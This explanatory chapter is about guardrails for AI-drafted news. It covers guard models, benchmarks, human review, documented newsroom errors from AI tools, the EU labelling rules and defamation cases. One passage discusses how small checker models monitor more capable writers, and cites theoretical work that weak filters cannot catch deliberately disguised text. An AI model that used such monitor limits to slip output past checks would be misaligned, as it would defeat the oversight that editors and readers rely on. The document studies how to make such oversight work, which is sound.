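Guard models are usually small because they have to run on every text. The open ones in *UniGuard* (2026) have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and a publisher may use one to check drafts from a far more capable model. If that model writes that a council's pension fund "took a 40% haircut on its bonds", a checker that can't interpret "haircut" can't determine whether the council's minutes support the claim.

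However, checking a text can require less understanding than writing it. Comparing a vote count with the minutes is easier than composing the story, and the 8-billion-parameter FaithLens matched GPT-5.2 on average at checking claims against documents. A checker has to understand only the part of the text that its rule covers, which is a good reason to use small models for narrow questions. But a rule against misleading readers may cover the whole draft.

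*TRACE* found that larger versions of the same checker scored higher on responses. Qwen3Guard's F1 rose from 81.5% with 0.6 billion parameters to 83.6% with 8 billion, and Llama Guard 3's rose from 51% with 1 billion to 66% with 8 billion. Training mattered at least as much as size, since the smallest Qwen3Guard beat the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 by almost 19 points.

The guard models were much worse at quoting the words that justified their verdicts. The best had an F1 of only 14% on responses, measured by word overlap between its quotations and the reference evidence. An editor therefore can't rely on these models to find the faulty sentence. The low score doesn't prove that they misunderstood the texts, because developers had trained many of them to give labels rather than quotations.

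Small models wrote all the responses in *TRACE*, so the benchmark doesn't test checkers on text from much stronger models. According to some theoretical work, a filter with far less computing power than the writer can't catch every deliberately disguised text. But such proofs depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions and don't describe ordinary drafting errors.

A publisher can use a stronger judge instead. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two general models from Anthropic and Google scored the safety of 80 examples. Their scores for final responses had a correlation of 0.82 with people's scores, compared with 0.78 between two people. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, the older GPT-4o had an average kappa of 0.63 with human raters across languages. Strong judges can therefore agree with a typical rater about as well as another rater would. They cost more, and they may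 make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text.

They also can't supply facts that nobody gave them, such as whether a jury has reached its verdict. To find out whether its small checker misses breaches because of poor understanding or missing information, the publisher could run a stronger judge on those breaches twice, once with the background an editor would have and once without it. If the judge catches them from the text alone, a better model will help. If it needs the background, the publisher should give that to the existing checker and test again before paying for a larger one.

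## Human review and responsibility for what is published

Human review adds an editor's knowledge to the guardrail. For example, an editor often knows whether a jury has reached its verdict, or can call the court and ask. How much review adds depends on which drafts the editor sees, what evidence comes with them, and whether the editor can stop publication.

For the housing story, the editor needs the draft, the minutes, the result of every check and the claim that failed. With the draft alone, the editor can fix the grammar but can't tell whether the vote was seven to four or seven to five. The publishing system also has to hold the story until the editor responds. If it releases the story after ten minutes regardless, the review fails open and the story can be published unread.

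### Real review and nominal approval

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, with fact-checking as the minimum. Spell-checking doesn't count, nor does a written editorial policy, an automated review or a quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the text.

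It is hard for outsiders to prove that staff approved a text without properly reviewing it, but some errors suggest it. In 2026, The Baltimore Sun ran two stories about Maryland politics with a note that an AI tool had generated them, and said that staff had reviewed both. One story twice called Donald Trump, the sitting president, the "former president". The error led the paper's union to doubt that anyone had reviewed the stories, according to The Objective's *When The Baltimore Sun can't get journalists to lower their standards*.

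Tobitt lists several articles that still contained a chatbot's remarks to its user. A Telegraph story from May 2026 about Trump's dealings with China included a paragraph offering two more subheadings to keep up "that authoritative, broadsheet pace". In July a Facebook post by Bristol Live ended with an offer to write alternative headlines. A word list containing "Would you like me to" would catch many of these remarks with almost no effort, but a publisher that finds such a remark should also ask who approved the text.

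### Every item, flagged items or a sample

Suppose an editor at the regional publisher needs three minutes to check a draft against the meeting minutes. The table uses the publisher's usual day, when 100 of 10,000 drafts contain breaches and the check flags 387 drafts, 90 of them real breaches. It assumes for now that the editor never misses anything.

| What the editor reads | Items a day | Editor's time | Breaches found |
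|---|---|---|---|
| Every draft | 10,000 | 500 hours | 100 |
| Flagged drafts only | 387 | 19 hours | 90 |
| A random sample of drafts that passed | 200 | 10 hours | About one every five days |

Reading every draft would take about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Reading only the flagged drafts would take two or three, but they would never see the ten breaches that the check missed, and they couldn't discover kinds of breach that the publisher doesn't check for.

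A random sample measures what gets through, including problems nobody thought to write a rule about, but it stops very little. Editors who review 200 items a day should find about six breaches in a month, and if they find 20, something has probably changed. Small samples are easy to misread. If 300 items contain no breach, the publisher can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%, which is ten times the 0.1% rate in this example.

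Review after publication has the same limit. Bloomberg News had experts evaluate its AI-written summaries to improve the model, but The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 that had to be removed after they were published.

The regional publisher could reasonably combine the three by having a person read all court reports and election items, whatever the checks flag elsewhere, and a daily sample of the rest.

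### Errors that reached readers

The Daily Beast, an American news site, tried using AI to write "cheats", its 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite the experiment's guardrails. Other newsrooms have explained in more detail what went wrong.

In May 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken printed an AI-generated fact box beside a feature about an author, with mistakes about his prizes and books. Politiken had a tool that builds fact boxes from its own archive, and its procedures required a person to check and approve the result. The editor-in-chief told a trade magazine that someone had used an open AI tool instead and that nobody had verified the box. The paper published a correction. Either comparing the box with the archive or doing the required human check would probably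 have caught the mistakes. Politiken had no software to block a fact box until an editor's approval was on record.

In April 2026, The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as calling politicians who switch parties "turncoats". He hadn't said it. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter hadn't checked it. The newspaper corrected the article more than two weeks later. A faithfulness checker that accepts paraphrases might have passed the sentence, because Poilievre does hold a similar view. Searching the speech for the exact words inside the quotation marks would have been much simpler and worked better. If no transcript exists, a person should check the quotation.

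McClatchy, which owns The Sacramento Bee, uses an AI tool to rewrite its reporters' stories for different audiences. In April 2026, one of the Bee's rewrites, about sexual assault allegations against a congressman, conflated the experiences of different women. The reporters who wrote the original story had reviewed the rewrite, as company policy requires, but missed the mistake. *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review, also reports that the paper removed the erroneous line without publishing a correction.

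McClatchy disputes part of this account. It says the reporters confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor changed the line because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses it referred to. On either version, the checker had to confirm which woman made each allegation, not just that someone had made it, and that is difficult when none of the women is named.

During the 2024 Democratic convention, Politico posted AI-written "Live Summaries" at the top of its homepage. According to the union's account of an arbitrator's findings, reported in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025), nobody edited the summaries and they bypassed the normal publishing system, along with any checks that system contained.

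An arbitrator ruled in November 2025 that Politico had broken the AI protections in its contract with its journalists, which required notice, bargaining and human oversight (NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*). He accepted that AI was faster than people, but found that the tools, as Politico had used them, could not match people's accuracy. Politico later agreed to shut down a report-writing tool covered by the same ruling and not to bring back its AI summaries.

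### The Norwegian newsrooms

Some newspapers have people check every AI-assisted story. VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 new articles a day, and an AI model proposes headlines and search terms for all of them. A second model checks these suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the remaining suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

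These figures come from Trattner (2026), *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*. Trattner discloses that VG's owner partly funds the research centre he directs. Nobody at the newsrooms had measured how long checking takes.

Reporters at the regional daily Bergens Tidende write an estimated 15 to 20 stories a day, and AI produces a short version of each. The paper estimates that the reporter checks the short version in anything from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and an editor spends another minute or two on it. Writing it by hand would take three to five minutes, so the AI could save anywhere from nothing to about four minutes per story. The paper also estimates that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing main point. Its development editor wrote that he "almost never" sees hallucinations and knows of no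 critical mistake published this way.

Trattner attributes this to the reporter already knowing what the right answer looks like. That seems to explain the short review times, but at the regional publisher no reporter attended the planning meeting or wrote a first version. Every editor there has to read the minutes, so the Norwegian times are probably too low for its work. Knowing the story also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will find the error, since the Sacramento reporters missed it despite having written the original themselves.

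### How well people catch machine errors

In late 2022, the technology site CNET began publishing short financial explainers drafted by an AI tool. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. After outsiders found factual errors in one explainer, the same editorial team audited all 77 and corrected 41 of them, or 53%. A few needed substantial corrections, while others had transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague wording. The tool is long obsolete, but the case is still informative because the editors found faults in the audit that they had missed in ordinary editing.

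Part of the reason may be that people overlook what they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a news item is a different task, so the percentages may not carry over. If they did, the 63 people reading all 10,000 drafts would let about 30 breaches through, three times as many as the automatic check.

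Editors who read only flagged drafts find breaches more often, because 23% of those drafts contain a real one. The remaining 297 flags are false alarms, though, and people learn to dismiss alarms that are usually wrong. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of those overrides were justified because the alert was irrelevant to the patient, but dismissing alerts can become a habit. If the regional publisher's editors wrongly approved 10% of the real breaches in their queue, nine more would reach readers each day, raising the total from 10 to 19.

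A publisher can test its editors by adding drafts with known errors to the review queue and counting how many they stop, provided the software can never publish those drafts. Showing the failed claim next to the relevant passage of the minutes should also help, because the editor can then settle many flags in seconds. But it might tempt the editor to skip the rest of the item, so some of the planted errors should be in sentences that the checks did not flag.

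### News answers with no editor

Many people get news from chatbots and phone notifications without any editor reading it first. In December 2024 an AI-written notification from Apple falsely stated, under the BBC's name, that a murder suspect had shot himself. The BBC's own article had been correct. Apple suspended the feature the following month, according to Nieman Lab.

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union organised a much larger test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, then rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common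 and appeared in 31%. Major inaccuracies appeared in 20%.

The broadcasters compete with chatbots for readers, and they chose the questions and the standard. Newer models have since replaced the assistants they tested, so the rates are out of date. The ranking of faults is more useful to a publisher, because a reader who sees a link to a respectable source may not open it. Hackaday's *Why You Shouldn't Trade Walter Cronkite for an LLM* (2025) cites the broadcasters' finding that over a third of Britons trust AI summaries of the news.

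A publisher's results may also differ from those of a consumer chatbot, because publishers normally connect to a model through a developer interface. Safeguards that the model's maker added to its consumer website may not apply there, so a publisher should test the exact connection it uses to generate drafts.

### The European labelling duty

The EU's AI Act requires AI-generated text on matters of public interest to be labelled, unless the text has had human review and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, shortly after lawmakers changed other parts of the Act. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They did not delay the labelling duty. The only grace period in the Act's transparency rules gave makers of existing AI systems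 until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output.

The housing story clearly falls under the duty, since one of the European Commission's examples is an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. Product descriptions generally aren't covered unless they make claims about matters such as health or safety. A publisher outside the EU also has to comply if it foresees that people in the EU will use its AI-generated text, so an English newspaper with readers in the EU may be covered.

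A publisher's automated guardrails can't replace human review, however accurate they are. If editors at the regional publisher properly review the 387 flagged drafts, they can appear without a label. The other 9,613 have passed every check, but those on matters of public interest still need a label. Readers must be able to see the label when they first encounter the text, so a line in the website's terms and conditions isn't enough.

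If an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has approved an item, the exception no longer applies. Automatic repair therefore has to come before the review, and a rail that runs afterwards should block the item or return it for review. The publisher must also name the person, role or company with editorial responsibility and give their contact details where readers can easily find them.

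The exception gives publishers a reason to exaggerate their review, since an unlabelled story probably looks more trustworthy. A log of who read each item, which source they opened and what they changed would help distinguish real review from a click on "approve". Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though authorities can take a company's small size into account. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exception means.

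### Liability for false statements

Labelling AI text doesn't make a false accusation in it lawful. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich became the first in Germany to hold Google directly liable for defamation in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the court's preliminary injunction bans Google from repeating specific false claims about two publishing companies.

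Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the answers themselves. According to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*, the court rejected this argument, treating the summaries as new statements by Google and noting that the cited sources didn't support them. Google announced in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*), so the ruling may not stand.

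American courts have ruled both ways on early questions about liability for AI text, in cases with different facts. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The only person who saw the answer was a journalist who had read warnings about errors and didn't believe it. A newspaper would find it hard to use that defence, because it wants its readers to believe what it publishes.

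Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over false AI-generated claims that the state attorney general had sued it for deceptive sales practices. PPC Land reports that former customers told the company they had cancelled contracts after seeing the claims, a kind of evidence that Walters lacked. According to the complaint, as quoted in Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, none of the sources Google cited contained the claims. In January 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota sent an AI defamation case against Google, apparently this one, back to state court because Google had moved it too late (Mealey's, *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says*, 2026). The decision didn't settle whether Google is liable.

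Judges have let two other cases go forward despite attempts to end them early, though neither plaintiff has proved his claims. In July 2026 a judge ordered Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In September a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of a suit by James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, to proceed. Keene alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence.

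The clearest decision on responsibility is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. The correct rule was on another page of the same website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned negligent misinformation rather than defamation.

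In the Munich case, and in Wolf River's if its complaint is accurate, the summary contained claims that weren't in its cited sources. Faithfulness checks are meant to catch such errors, though they miss many. Keene's case is about what happens after somebody complains. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that false statements kept appearing until late September, long after he had told Google about them.

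The regional publisher could easily make the same mistake. Correcting one story leaves the source document and the prompt unchanged, so the model may write the same false sentence again the following week. When an editor upholds a complaint, somebody should also correct or annotate the source document, add the false claim to the test drafts, and have a person review every new item that mentions the complainant until the checks reliably catch the claim.
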